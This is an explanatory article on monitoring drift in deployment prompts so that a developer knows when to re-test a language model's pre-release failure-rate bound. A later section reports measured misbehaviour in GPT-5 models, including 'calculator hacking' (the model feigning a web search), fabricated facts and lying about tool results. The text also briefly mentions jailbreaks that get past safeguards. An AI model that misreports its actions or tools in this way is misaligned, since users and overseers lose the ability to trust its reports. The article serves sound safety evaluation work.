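# Detecting drift in deployment prompts to trigger re-evaluation of failure-rate bounds

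## What a pre-release bound says and how drift breaks it

Before releasing a language model, a developer can run it on a sample of prompts, grade each output, and compute an upper limit on how often the model fails. That limit holds for the mix of prompts in the sample. Once the model is in use, the mix changes, and the limit does not cover the new mix. Drift detection compares incoming prompts with the tested ones so the developer can notice the change and test again.

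A *failure* is any output that breaks a standard the developer wrote down beforehand, such as a wrong dose or a leaked home address. The *failure rate* is the share of prompts, drawn from a stated traffic mix, on which the model fails. The *pre-release bound* is an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, computed from tests before launch.

### The failure rate as an average over prompts

Reliability engineers have long described the use of a program by its operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs it receives in service. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks under a given profile, which for a single task is one minus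 the failure rate. A benchmark score does not provide this probability, because the benchmark's mix of questions may not match what any group of users asks.

Sort the prompts into topics. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the *topic shares*, meaning the fraction of prompts that fall in each topic, and f₁, f₂ and so on for the failure rates within the topics. Then

failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_K f_K

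where K is the number of topics. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use the same sum for systems built from several cooperating models. They ask that the assessor draw the topics so that prompts within one are alike in difficulty, a condition that turns out to matter.

The same model's failure rate can change greatly when only the shares change. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. The model would fail on 12.7% of tasks if nine in ten resembled the easier set and the rest the harder one, and on 41.2% if those shares were reversed.

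Each topic's failure rate is also an average, taken over the prompts in the topic and over the randomness in the model's answers. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to the same query and found that many queries produce the unwanted behavior with a small but non-zero probability, including queries that the model refuses most of the time.

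### The bound from a run with no failures

Suppose a developer draws n prompts independently from the traffic mix and the model passes on all of them. The failure rate need not be zero. If it is r, one test comes out clean with probability 1 − r, and all n come out clean with probability (1 − r)^n. The larger r is, the less likely the clean run. The bound is the value of r at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

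(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n.

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. Hanley published it in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who reported complication rates of zero to use it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. For published series of keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries, they found that the upper limit on the injury rate ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

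For n = 30,000, the exact formula gives 0.00009985 and the shortcut gives 0.0001, so 30,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At a million prompts a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean a hundred failures a day.

A single failure among the 30,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the bound for any number of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful outputs, but for one fixed prompt at a time rather than a traffic mix. The paper also uses a two-sided interval, which replaces the 0.05 in the formula above with 0.025. With that convention, 30,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 1.2 in 10,000, so a developer should publish the convention along with the bound.

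According to Zhao, this kind of calculation assumes independent draws from the mix of prompts in use, a fixed configuration, and a grader that labels outputs correctly. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even before launch. Responses to prompts from the same user or conversation tend to fail together, so 2,000 of them can carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, the same clean run supports only a bound twice as high, 2 in 10,000.

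The bound assumes that test prompts are drawn from the same mix as deployment prompts. Drift breaks this assumption, which takes some effort to satisfy even on launch day. If people write the test prompts to be difficult, for example, the bound applies to difficult prompts rather than to the deployment mix. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gets closer to that mix. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. This gives a sample of real traffic, but only from the past. Jones and colleagues similarly note that beta-test data can narrow the gap between test and deployment prompts but does not account for shifts over time.

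### An invented assistant

The following hypothetical example keeps the same numbers from here on. A developer tests a general-purpose assistant on 30,000 prompts, 150 of which ask about medication. The developer finds no failures and states a pre-release bound of 1 in 10,000. Some months after launch, medication questions have grown to 2% of traffic, and the other topics' shares have shrunk proportionally. The last column of the table gives the *share ratio*, a topic's share in live traffic divided by its share in the tested mix.

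| Topic | Tests | Share in tested mix | Later share of traffic | Share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12,000 | 40% | 39.4% | 0.985 |
| Writing | 10,500 | 35% | 34.5% | 0.985 |
| General information | 7,350 | 24.5% | 24.1% | 0.985 |
| Medication questions | 150 | 0.5% | 2% | 4 |

Medication questions have risen from 0.5% to 2% of traffic, while the other 98% still concerns coding, writing or general information. Suppose the model fails on 1 in 100 medication questions and never on anything else. In the tested mix, its failure rate is 0.005 × 0.01, or 0.5 in 10,000, which is half the bound. With medication at 2% of traffic, the rate is 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the bound. This small shift in traffic breaks the bound without any change to the model or error in the developer's arithmetic.

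The tests could also have missed the weakness. A model that fails on 1 in 100 medication questions has a 22% chance of passing all 150. On their own, those 150 passes support a bound of only about 2% on the failure rate for medication questions. The much lower overall bound rests almost entirely on the other 29,850 prompts, and it holds only while people seldom ask about medication.

*Drift* means a change over time in the distribution of prompts that the deployed model receives. *Harmful drift* is drift that raises the failure rate beyond a stated tolerance. Much drift is not harmful. For example, if the invented assistant never fails on coding, and coding grows from 40% to 55% of traffic while every other category's share shrinks, its failure rate falls. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that classify rows of a table, points out that monitors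 which compare only inputs respond to such benign shifts too.

Drift can also happen within a topic. Medication questions might stay at 0.5% of traffic but shift from headache tablets for adults to doses for infants. The topic shares would not change, but the failure rate within the medication topic would rise because its prompts had become harder. This breaks the condition about equal difficulty, and broader topics leave more room for such shifts. Changes in phrasing can matter too. Zhao cites an experiment in which reformatting prompts without altering their meaning changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points.

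Most causes of drift are ordinary. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools, privacy updates that change which data the developer can sample, and seasonal patterns of use. Some drift is deliberate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, can make a failure far more common in deployment than before. Attackers adjust to the defences they meet, so a bound computed from ordinary traffic offers little protection against them.

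### Changes in the prompts and changes in behavior

The failure rate can also rise when the prompts don't change. The developer may install new weights (the numbers in the model set by training), rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text), or connect a different search tool. The model then fails on prompts it used to handle, or handles prompts it used to fail on. In the sum above, this changes the failure rates within topics but not the topic shares.

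The machine-learning literature has names for the two situations. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines "covariate shift" as a change in the inputs while the relation between input and correct output stays the same, and "concept shift" as a change in that relation. Concept shift can happen without any action by the developer. For example, a model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain when asked which team Messi plays for. That answer is now a failure because Messi has moved to Inter Miami, even though neither the prompt nor the model has changed.

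Changing the grader alters the measured failure rate even when the service stays the same. Zhao therefore recommends that developers keep separate version records for the service and the grading procedure.

Comparing prompts can reveal only a change in the prompts. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) shows that detectors which look at inputs alone miss every case in which behavior changes but the inputs do not. A larger sample cannot remove this limit. Detectors that track a model's errors raise an alarm when only the inputs have changed, and wrongly indicate a change in behavior. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, cannot directly test how outcomes depend on inputs.

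A release log is more reliable than any statistic for detecting changes that the developer makes. New weights or a new system prompt call for new tests even if the traffic stays the same. A company that rents the model from its developer is at a disadvantage because it may not hear of every update. When the developer's changes coincide with changes in traffic, their effects are hard to separate afterwards. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates varied considerably within a single deployment, but the system prompt was also updated during those weeks, so they could not attribute the variation to traffic alone.

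### Comparing prompts

To compare prompts in bulk, a developer first uses a separate, usually much smaller model to turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts get embeddings that are close together. For example, "How much ibuprofen can I take?" and "What's the maximum dose of Advil?" have almost no words in common, but a good embedding model gives them similar embeddings. Zhao cautions that two prompts can have neighboring embeddings without being the same request, so closeness does not guarantee equal risk.

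A *topic cluster* is a group of prompts whose embeddings lie near one another. An algorithm finds the groups, and a person or a language model names each one, for example "medication questions", after reading a few of its prompts. Each new prompt then goes to the nearest cluster, and a topic's share is the fraction of new prompts in its cluster.

The developer compares two sets of prompts. The *reference sample* is a fixed set. In the invented example, it is the 30,000 test prompts, because the bound is based on them. The *live window* is a recent batch of live traffic, such as the latest day's prompts, and it moves forward as new prompts arrive.

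Monitoring prompts is a somewhat indirect way to track failures, which are what the developer cares about. But failures are rare, and finding them requires grading outputs. In the deployments that Williams and colleagues studied, categories of disallowed content appeared at rates from 0.1 to about 110 per 100,000 of the model's turns, and the graders were reasoning models running at high effort. Prompts are already available, and sorting one by topic takes very little work.

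Among 1,000 prompts to the invented assistant, about 5 concern medication in the tested mix and about 20 do after the drift. Chance alone would produce a jump that large less than once in a million such batches. If the developer instead grades the model's answers to those 1,000 prompts, and the model fails on 1 in 100 medication questions, the expected number of failures rises from 0.05 to 0.2. Even after the drift, the developer has an 82% chance of finding no failures.

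## How much drift the bound can absorb

Traffic changes a little every day, and most of the changes are harmless. Before choosing a detector, a developer has to work out how large a change must be to matter. The developer can only calculate a worst case, the highest failure rate that a given change in topic shares could produce, because 30,000 clean test results don't show which topics the model's remaining failures belong to.

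### Three limits on the new failure rate

Write F for the failure rate in the tested mix and G for the failure rate in live traffic. As before, p₁, p₂ and so on are the tested topic shares, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the failure rates within topics. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the live topic shares. Suppose for now that the failure rates within topics stay the same. Then

F = Σ pᵢfᵢ and G = Σ qᵢfᵢ

where Σ means a sum over all topics. Statisticians have several ways to measure how far the live shares are from the tested shares, and each gives an upper limit on G.

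The *total variation distance* is the total share gained by the topics that grew. The failure rate changes by

G − F = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)fᵢ

Topics that shrank cannot add to this sum. A topic that grew adds at most its gain in share, because fᵢ cannot exceed 1. Therefore

G ≤ F + total variation distance

The *chi-square divergence* is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. It gives a change in a small topic more weight than an equal change in a large one. Write wᵢ for the share ratio qᵢ/pᵢ, so that the divergence becomes Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − 1)². The terms pᵢ(wᵢ − 1) add up to zero, so subtracting the constant F from every fᵢ makes no difference to the change in the failure rate:

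G − F = Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − 1)(fᵢ − F)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, the right-hand side is at most the square root of Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − 1)² times Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − F)². The first of these sums is the chi-square divergence, and the second is the variance of the failure rate across topics. That variance equals Σ pᵢfᵢ² − F². Since fᵢ lies between 0 and 1, fᵢ² is no larger than fᵢ, and the variance is at most F − F², or F(1 − F). Therefore

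G ≤ F + √(chi-square divergence × F × (1 − F))

The share ratios also give a limit directly. Since qᵢ = pᵢwᵢ, the new failure rate is Σ pᵢwᵢfᵢ. Putting the largest share ratio in place of every wᵢ can only raise the sum, so

G ≤ largest share ratio × F

The developer does not know F, only that it is below the pre-release bound with 95% confidence. All three limits rise with F, at least while F is below one half. The developer can therefore put the bound in place of F and keep the same confidence. For the invented assistant, with a bound of 1 in 10,000 and medication questions up from 0.5% to 2% of traffic, the results are very different:

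| Measure of drift | Value | Limit on the new failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.015 | 1.5%, or 151 in 10,000 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.045 | 0.22%, or 22 in 10,000 |
| Largest share ratio | 4 | 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000 |

### Why rare failures weaken two of the limits

All three limits are correct, but the total variation limit is 151 times the original bound, which is too high to be useful. It is this high because it adds a fixed amount to the failure rate, however small that rate was. If the developer had run ten times as many tests and obtained a bound of 1 in 100,000, the total variation limit would still be about 1.5%. The chi-square limit would fall to 0.07%, which is 68 times the new bound, and the share-ratio limit would fall to 4 in 100,000, still four times the bound.

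For common failures, the order of the three limits reverses. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies a language model that withholds answers when unsure. Chen and Li choose the cutoff so that the model answers at most 6.5% of problems wrongly on average, and prove that on a different set of problems this rate rises by at most the total variation distance. With a starting rate of 6.5% and the drift in the table above, the total variation limit is 8%, the chi-square limit is 11.7%, and the share-ratio limit is 26%. Total variation therefore gives the tightest limit for their problem, but it is too loose for failures that happen once in 10,000 prompts.

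Each limit has to cover every drift that gives the same total variation distance or chi-square divergence. The total variation distance would also be 0.015 if a completely new topic took up 1.5% of traffic, and the model might fail on every prompt in it. The chi-square divergence would also be 0.045 if a topic with 0.01% of the tests had grown 22-fold, and the model might fail on every prompt in that topic too. But the developer can rule out both cases from the full table of topic shares.

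The chi-square limit is loose mainly because its proof replaces the variance of the failure rate across topics with F(1 − F). The Cauchy–Schwarz step cannot be improved in general, because *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) gives a formula in which the chi-square divergence equals the largest possible ratio of the squared change in an average to the variance. If all the failures concern medication, F = 0.0001 means that the model fails on 2% of medication questions. The variance across topics is then about 0.000002, while F(1 − F) is about 0.0001. With the smaller number, the chi-square formula gives a limit of 4 in 10,000, the same as the share-ratio limit.

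Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) faced the same difficulty in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, which studies how much the probability of a rare event changes when a model's parameters change slightly. They found a classical limit based on variance "rather useless", because the relative change it permits grows as one over the square root of the probability. They instead use Rényi divergences, which average powers of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. High powers give the largest ratios most of the weight, and as the power increases, the corresponding limit on the failure rate approaches the share-ratio limit.

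*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) similarly extends the chi-square limit, which is the case of power 2, to higher powers. With power 4, its formula gives a limit of about 0.09% for the invented assistant, less than half the chi-square limit. No higher power brings it below about 0.07%, so the share-ratio limit is still both lower and simpler.

### When the share-ratio limit is exact

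No proof that uses only the topic shares and F can give a limit below 4 in 10,000. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, solve a problem of the same form. They work out how far an attacker who alters an input can lower the probability of a correct classification when the system adds random noise to its inputs. They group the noisy inputs by how much more likely the attack makes them, sort the groups by this ratio, and assign the known probability to the groups in order until none is left.

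To find the highest possible failure rate after drift, the developer sorts topics by share ratio and assigns failures to the fastest-growing topic first. In the invented example, medication questions make up 0.5% of the tested mix and failures at most 0.01%, so the failures could all be on medication questions. In that case, the model would fail on 2% of medication questions, and if these grew to 2% of traffic, the overall failure rate would be exactly 4 in 10,000. The share-ratio limit is exact whenever the fastest-growing topic had a tested share of at least F.

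When that topic is smaller, some failures must lie elsewhere, and the limit is too high. A more general formula handles this case. For any number c of at least 1,

G ≤ c × F + Σ max(qᵢ − c × pᵢ, 0)

The sum adds up the amount by which each topic's live share exceeds c times its tested share, and the formula assumes that the model fails on all of this excess. Setting c = 1 gives the total variation limit, while setting c to the largest share ratio makes the sum zero and leaves the share-ratio limit. This sum is called a hockey-stick divergence. According to Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, divergences of this kind characterize the tightest possible guarantees in certification problems, though their paper is about attackers who tamper with training data.

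For example, suppose a topic has only one of the 30,000 tests, and its share triples in deployment while the other shares barely change. The share-ratio limit is 3 in 10,000. With c = 1, the formula gives only about 1.7 in 10,000, because the topic has too few prompts to contain all the failures.

### The same limit from test counts

The closest published match to the share-ratio limit comes from nuclear engineering. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) considers software that shuts down a reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers test the software on several types of simulated incident, but the mix may differ in operation. For the British power station Sizewell B, engineers ran 5,000 simulated incidents to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

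Suppose the model passes n₁ tests on the first topic, n₂ on the second, and so on, with no failures at all. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any combination of failure rates that would make this clean run less than 5% likely. The combinations that remain satisfy

(1 − f₁)^n₁ × (1 − f₂)^n₂ × … ≥ 0.05

Since (1 − f)^n is never larger than e^(−nf), they also satisfy

n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + … ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3

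The left-hand side is the number of failures one would expect in the tests. A clean run limits this number to about 3 but leaves open how the expected failures divide among topics. The live failure rate is highest when all of them fall in the topic with the largest ratio of live share to number of tests, so

G ≤ 3 × largest value of qᵢ/nᵢ

For medication this is 3 × 0.02/150, or 4 in 10,000, as before. The version with counts is easier to use because the developer needs only the number of tests in each topic and the topic's live share, whether or not the tests matched the traffic on launch day.

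Bishop and Povyakalo also describe the loss in terms of "relevant" tests. After the drift, medication prompts would make up 2% of a representative sample. The developer has only 150 medication tests, enough for a representative sample of 7,500. The other 22,500 tests are surplus coding, writing and general-information prompts, which don't lower the bound. By the rule of three, 7,500 tests without a failure support a bound of 4 in 10,000.

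In the numerical example, 3,000 clean tests cover five types of incident, and the rarest type has only six tests, or 0.2%. If that type grows to 10.2% of incidents, the bound rises from 0.1% to 4%. The shortcut using the largest share ratio gives 5.1%. It overshoots because e^(−nf) is a poor approximation to (1 − f)^n when n is as small as 6, but this error can only make the bound too high.

An earlier formula by Ehrenberger can instead give a bound that is too low. It amounts to multiplying the old bound by one plus the chi-square divergence. Bishop and Povyakalo show that in their example it gives far less than the true 4%. For the invented assistant it gives 1.05 in 10,000, but the true rate after the drift could be 2 in 10,000, as in the earlier case of a model that fails on 1 in 100 medication questions. The chi-square divergence averages over topics, so a steep rise in one small topic's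 share of prompts hardly affects it.

### A rule for when to re-evaluate

The share-ratio limit leads directly to a rule. Suppose the developer has promised that the model fails on at most 2 in 10,000 prompts, and the tests gave a bound of 1 in 10,000. The promise holds as long as no topic's share ratio exceeds 2. In general,

re-evaluate when the largest share ratio reaches (promised failure rate) / (pre-release bound)

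The table shows the live share at which each topic of the invented assistant would trigger a re-evaluation.

| Topic | Tested share | Share at which the ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 80% |
| Writing | 35% | 70% |
| General information | 24.5% | 49% |
| Medication questions | 0.5% | 1% |

In practice, this rule mostly matters for small topics. Coding would have to make up more than four fifths of traffic to trigger it, but medication questions would trigger it if their share rose by only half a percentage point. The developer should act well before that share reaches 2%.

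The limit depends only on the largest ratio. If two small topics both double, the limit is still twice the bound, because no failure can belong to both topics. Topics that shrink never trigger the rule.

The same guarantee of 2 in 10,000 would be much harder to monitor with total variation, because the total variation distance would have to stay below 0.0001. With a live window of 30,000 prompts, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.003. Reducing that noise to 0.0001 would take a window of about 34 million prompts.

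The rule also shows how much drift the developer left room for before launch. If the promised rate equals the bound, the ratio is 1 and practically any drift breaks the guarantee. With a promised rate of 2 in 10,000, 30,000 clean tests allow a topic's share of traffic to double, and 60,000 allow it to quadruple. A developer who expects traffic to change a lot can run more tests before launch or promise a higher failure rate.

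### Topics that the tests missed

If a topic had no tests at all, its share ratio is infinite and the share-ratio limit fails. The chi-square divergence is infinite too. In this case the developer has to split the live failure rate into two parts:

G ≤ (largest share ratio among tested topics) × F + (share of the untested topic) × (its failure rate)

An untested topic's failure rate could be 100%, so its whole share of traffic is added to the limit. Suppose people start asking the invented assistant about doses for their pets, and none of the test prompts concerned animals. If the other share ratios stay close to 1, the promised rate of 2 in 10,000 leaves room for 1 in 10,000 more. The new topic uses up this room when it reaches 0.01% of traffic, or 100 prompts a day out of a million.

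Even a modest number of tests on the new topic helps a lot. If the developer tests 150 questions about pets and finds no failures, the topic is in the same position as medication, and the calculation with test counts allows it to make up as much as 1% of traffic. One or two tests barely help, because at 95% confidence, one test without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of 95%.

Total variation stays finite when new topics appear, and so does the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance to derive a limit that needs only the average and variance of a model's errors on the original data, and apply it to large image classifiers. Their formula gives 0.66% for the invented assistant. Most of this is an allowance for prompts unlike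 any in the tests, on which the model might always fail. This allowance makes sense if the developer has only an overall distance, with no list of topics. If the developer has a list, it is better to count the unfamiliar prompts and add their actual share.

To count prompts on untested topics, the developer has to detect them. A program that assigns every prompt to the nearest topic cluster will put questions about pets, an untested topic, in the cluster for medication, a tested one, so the medication topic will appear to have grown. One remedy is to leave a prompt unassigned when it is too far from every cluster, and to treat all unassigned prompts as untested.

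### How finely to divide the topics

The limit also depends on the developer's choice of topics, which has been held fixed so far. Suppose 120 of the 150 medication tests are about doses for adults and 30 are about doses for children, and most of the growth came from questions about children.

| Topic | Share in tested mix | Later share of traffic | Share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medication questions | 0.5% | 2% | 4 |
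| Doses for adults | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Doses for children | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12 |

The limit is 4 in 10,000 when medication is one topic and 12 in 10,000 when it is split into two. Splitting a topic can raise the largest share ratio but never lower it. This is because a topic's ratio is the average of its subtopics' ratios, weighted by their tested shares, so at least one subtopic's ratio must be at least as large as the topic's. In this example, the split also raises the chi-square divergence from 0.045 to about 0.125, while the total variation distance stays at 0.015 because both subtopics grew.

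The right limit depends on whether questions about children are harder for the model. If the failure rate is the same for both kinds of medication question, the limit of 4 is valid and the split is needlessly strict. If all the failures concern children, the limit of 4 is too low. For example, a model that failed on 10% of questions about children would have a 4% chance of passing all 30 tests, and would reach 12 failures in 10,000 after the drift.

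Coarse topics can also hide drift within a topic. If questions about children grow from a fifth to three fifths of medication traffic while medication stays at 0.5% of all traffic, every share ratio in the coarse table is 1, but the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

Dividing topics ever more finely doesn't solve the problem either. If every distinct prompt were its own topic, almost all live prompts would be untested, and the limit would be close to 100%. The share-ratio limit is informative only because the developer assumes that tests on some prompts are evidence about others. Zhao recommends a level of detail that is relevant to the reliability claim and that the available data can support, and proposes judging a set of topics by whether it helps predict failures in later use. For medication questions, that could mean splitting by the patient's age, since a mistake about a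 child's dose is more likely and more dangerous, but not by time of day, which would probably just add noise.

Differences in wording raise a similar problem. Zhao treats the ways real users phrase a request as a separate distribution. If the developer sampled the test prompts from real traffic, the failure rate for each topic already averages over these phrasings, and Zhao warns against counting the same variation twice. But if the developer wrote one tidy prompt per question, the tests give little information about messier phrasings.

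### Small counts and determined users

The rule refers to true shares, but the developer sees only samples. Suppose there are 1,000 topics with 30 tests each, and the live window holds 10,000 prompts, about 10 per topic. Even without drift, three or four topics will have at least 20 prompts by chance and reach a share ratio of 2. If the developer can sort all of a day's million prompts, each topic has about 1,000, and a doubling by chance is practically impossible.

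Chance can also hide a real rise. If 80 prompts in a window of 10,000 concern medication, the share ratio appears to be 1.6, but the 95% upper limit on medication's share is 0.96%, which gives a ratio of 1.9. Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible usage patterns when the data do not support a single one. Using the upper end of the range is the cautious choice for the rule, but it triggers more unnecessary re-evaluations.

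Larger samples do not help against people who are looking for failures. All the limits assume that live prompts within a topic are like the test prompts in that topic. Someone who has found a way around the model's safeguards will reuse it and share it, and the model may fail on nearly all of those prompts. If such prompts make up 2 in 10,000 and the model fails on every one, they account for the entire promised failure rate. If they look like coding questions, they raise coding's share only from 40% to about 40.01%, so its share ratio stays close to 1.

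Under the limit, deliberate misuse is an untested topic, so its whole share of prompts counts. That share is hard to measure because people who want to get past a safeguard have a reason to make their prompts look ordinary. A promise about the failure rate is easier to keep if it covers only ordinary use. The developer should state whether the promise also covers deliberate misuse.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

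One can object that the share-ratio limit assumes the worst case, in which all the failures are in the topic that grew, even though most growth is unrelated to the model's weaknesses. If the invented assistant's failures were all in coding, the rise in medication questions would slightly lower its failure rate.

But the coincidence is more plausible for small topics, which have the fewest tests. A weakness in medication could easily go unnoticed in 150 tests, whereas 12,000 coding tests would probably have revealed one in coding. And if the model fails only on medication questions, its failure rate does quadruple.

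Another method is to bound each topic's failure rate separately and add up the bounds, weighted by live shares. For all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of 98.75%. For coding, 12,000 clean tests then give a bound of 3.7 in 10,000, and for medication, 150 clean tests give 2.9%. The weighted sum of the four bounds is about 10 in 10,000, two and a half times the share-ratio limit. This method is more pessimistic because it allows for an undetected weakness in every topic at once. Bishop and Povyakalo's calculation treats the clean run as a single piece of evidence, so it allows only about 3 expected failures in total across the topics.

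Separate bounds are tighter than the share-ratio limit when the tests have found failures and the developer knows which topics they came from. Suppose 30 of the 12,000 coding tests had failed and all the other tests had passed. The overall bound would be about 13.6 in 10,000, and the share-ratio limit after the drift would be 54 in 10,000. The share-ratio limit multiplies the coding failures by four even though coding's share has not grown. Separate bounds for the four topics, weighted by live shares, give about 23 in 10,000. Their advantage is larger when more of the failures found are outside the growing topic.

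The per-topic bounds also give a ceiling for every possible mix of the tested topics, since an average cannot exceed its largest component. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, showed something similar for conventional software, where the rates at which a program executes each segment of its code can sometimes be used to derive a maximum failure rate for any change in use. For the invented assistant with its clean run, the ceiling is 2%, the bound for medication questions, because traffic could consist entirely of them. To lower the ceiling to 2 in 10,000, the developer would need about 15,000 clean tests in each topic. That is 60,000 tests for four topics, twice the original number, but 3 million for 200 topics.

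A weaker assumption about future traffic greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If the developer is confident that none of the 200 topics will ever exceed 5% of traffic, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires only about 750 clean tests per topic, or 150,000 in all. Monitoring is also simpler, since it only has to check that no topic passes 5% and that no new topic appears.

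## What traffic drift has done to measured failure rates

The share-ratio limit gives the highest failure rate that a change in topic shares could cause, but it doesn't show how much ordinary drift tends to change the rate. Several studies from 2026 bear on this question. In the most direct comparison, two to three months of drift changed the rate of each kind of misbehavior by a factor of at most about 2.5.

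### Separating drift from other errors

Williams and colleagues made that comparison with about 1.3 million conversations from four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual text, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. They had each new model answer prompts from an older model's traffic and used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after launch. For GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before looking at the live results.

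OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) expresses forecast errors as factors and reports a median error of 1.5 times. If the live rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 in 100,000 are both off by that factor. Factors suit a developer with a pre-release bound because the room for drift is also a ratio, the promised failure rate divided by the bound.

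A forecast can go wrong because the prompts have changed or because the simulator differs from the live service, for instance in how it runs web searches. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer two sets of prompts in the same simulator, one from GPT-5.2's traffic in December 2025 and January 2026 and one from GPT-5.4's own traffic in March 2026. The graders were also the same, so any difference between the two failure rates comes from the prompts or from chance. The gap between the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own prompts and the live rate measures the simulator's error.

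The worst forecast among the 20 categories was off by a factor of 21. If the change in prompts had been the only source of error, the worst would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The table shows every category where the forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of two or more, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Forecast | Live rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |
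| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 times |

All five forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for anyone relying on them, but drift may explain only part of each error. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to the simulator, and suspect that the main problem was software, since fixed, that produced replies differently from the live service. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Assuming that this behavior would continue at GPT-5.2's live rate of 11 in 100,000 would have given a much better forecast.

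Old prompts closely predicted the failure rate in another category, the model lying about its tools. The rate rose from 65 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation using GPT-5.2's prompts had forecast 198. Most of this increase probably came from the new model, since it also appeared on the old traffic.

### How far to trust the factor of 2.5

The two sets of prompts were only 6 to 15 weeks apart, so the factor of 2.5 is weak evidence about the effect of a year of drift. It also reflects a change of model, in addition to changes in what users ask, because each simulated conversation contains earlier replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in the older set and GPT-5.4 wrote in the newer one.

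Chance adds to the differences in rare categories. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations contains two cases on average, but a second sample could contain five. Part of the 2.5-fold difference could therefore be noise.

The traffic was also only part of what OpenAI's models receive. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and prompts that other companies' software sends directly to the models. This last kind could plausibly drift faster than ordinary chat, because one large customer can add many similar prompts in a day.

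For the invented assistant, the developer promised a failure rate of at most 2 in 10,000 and has a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate had been at the bound, a 2.5-fold rise would take it to 2.5 in 10,000, which exceeds the promised limit. If the true rate had been 0.5 in 10,000, as when the model fails on 1 in 100 medication questions, it would rise only to 1.25 in 10,000. The 2.5-fold rise was the largest change among 20 categories. A developer who counts all failures together would probably see a smaller change, because increases in some categories would offset decreases in others.

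### Variation during a single deployment

Williams and colleagues also compared misbehavior rates from week to week. In the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. In the categories with the largest changes, replacing the model made more difference.

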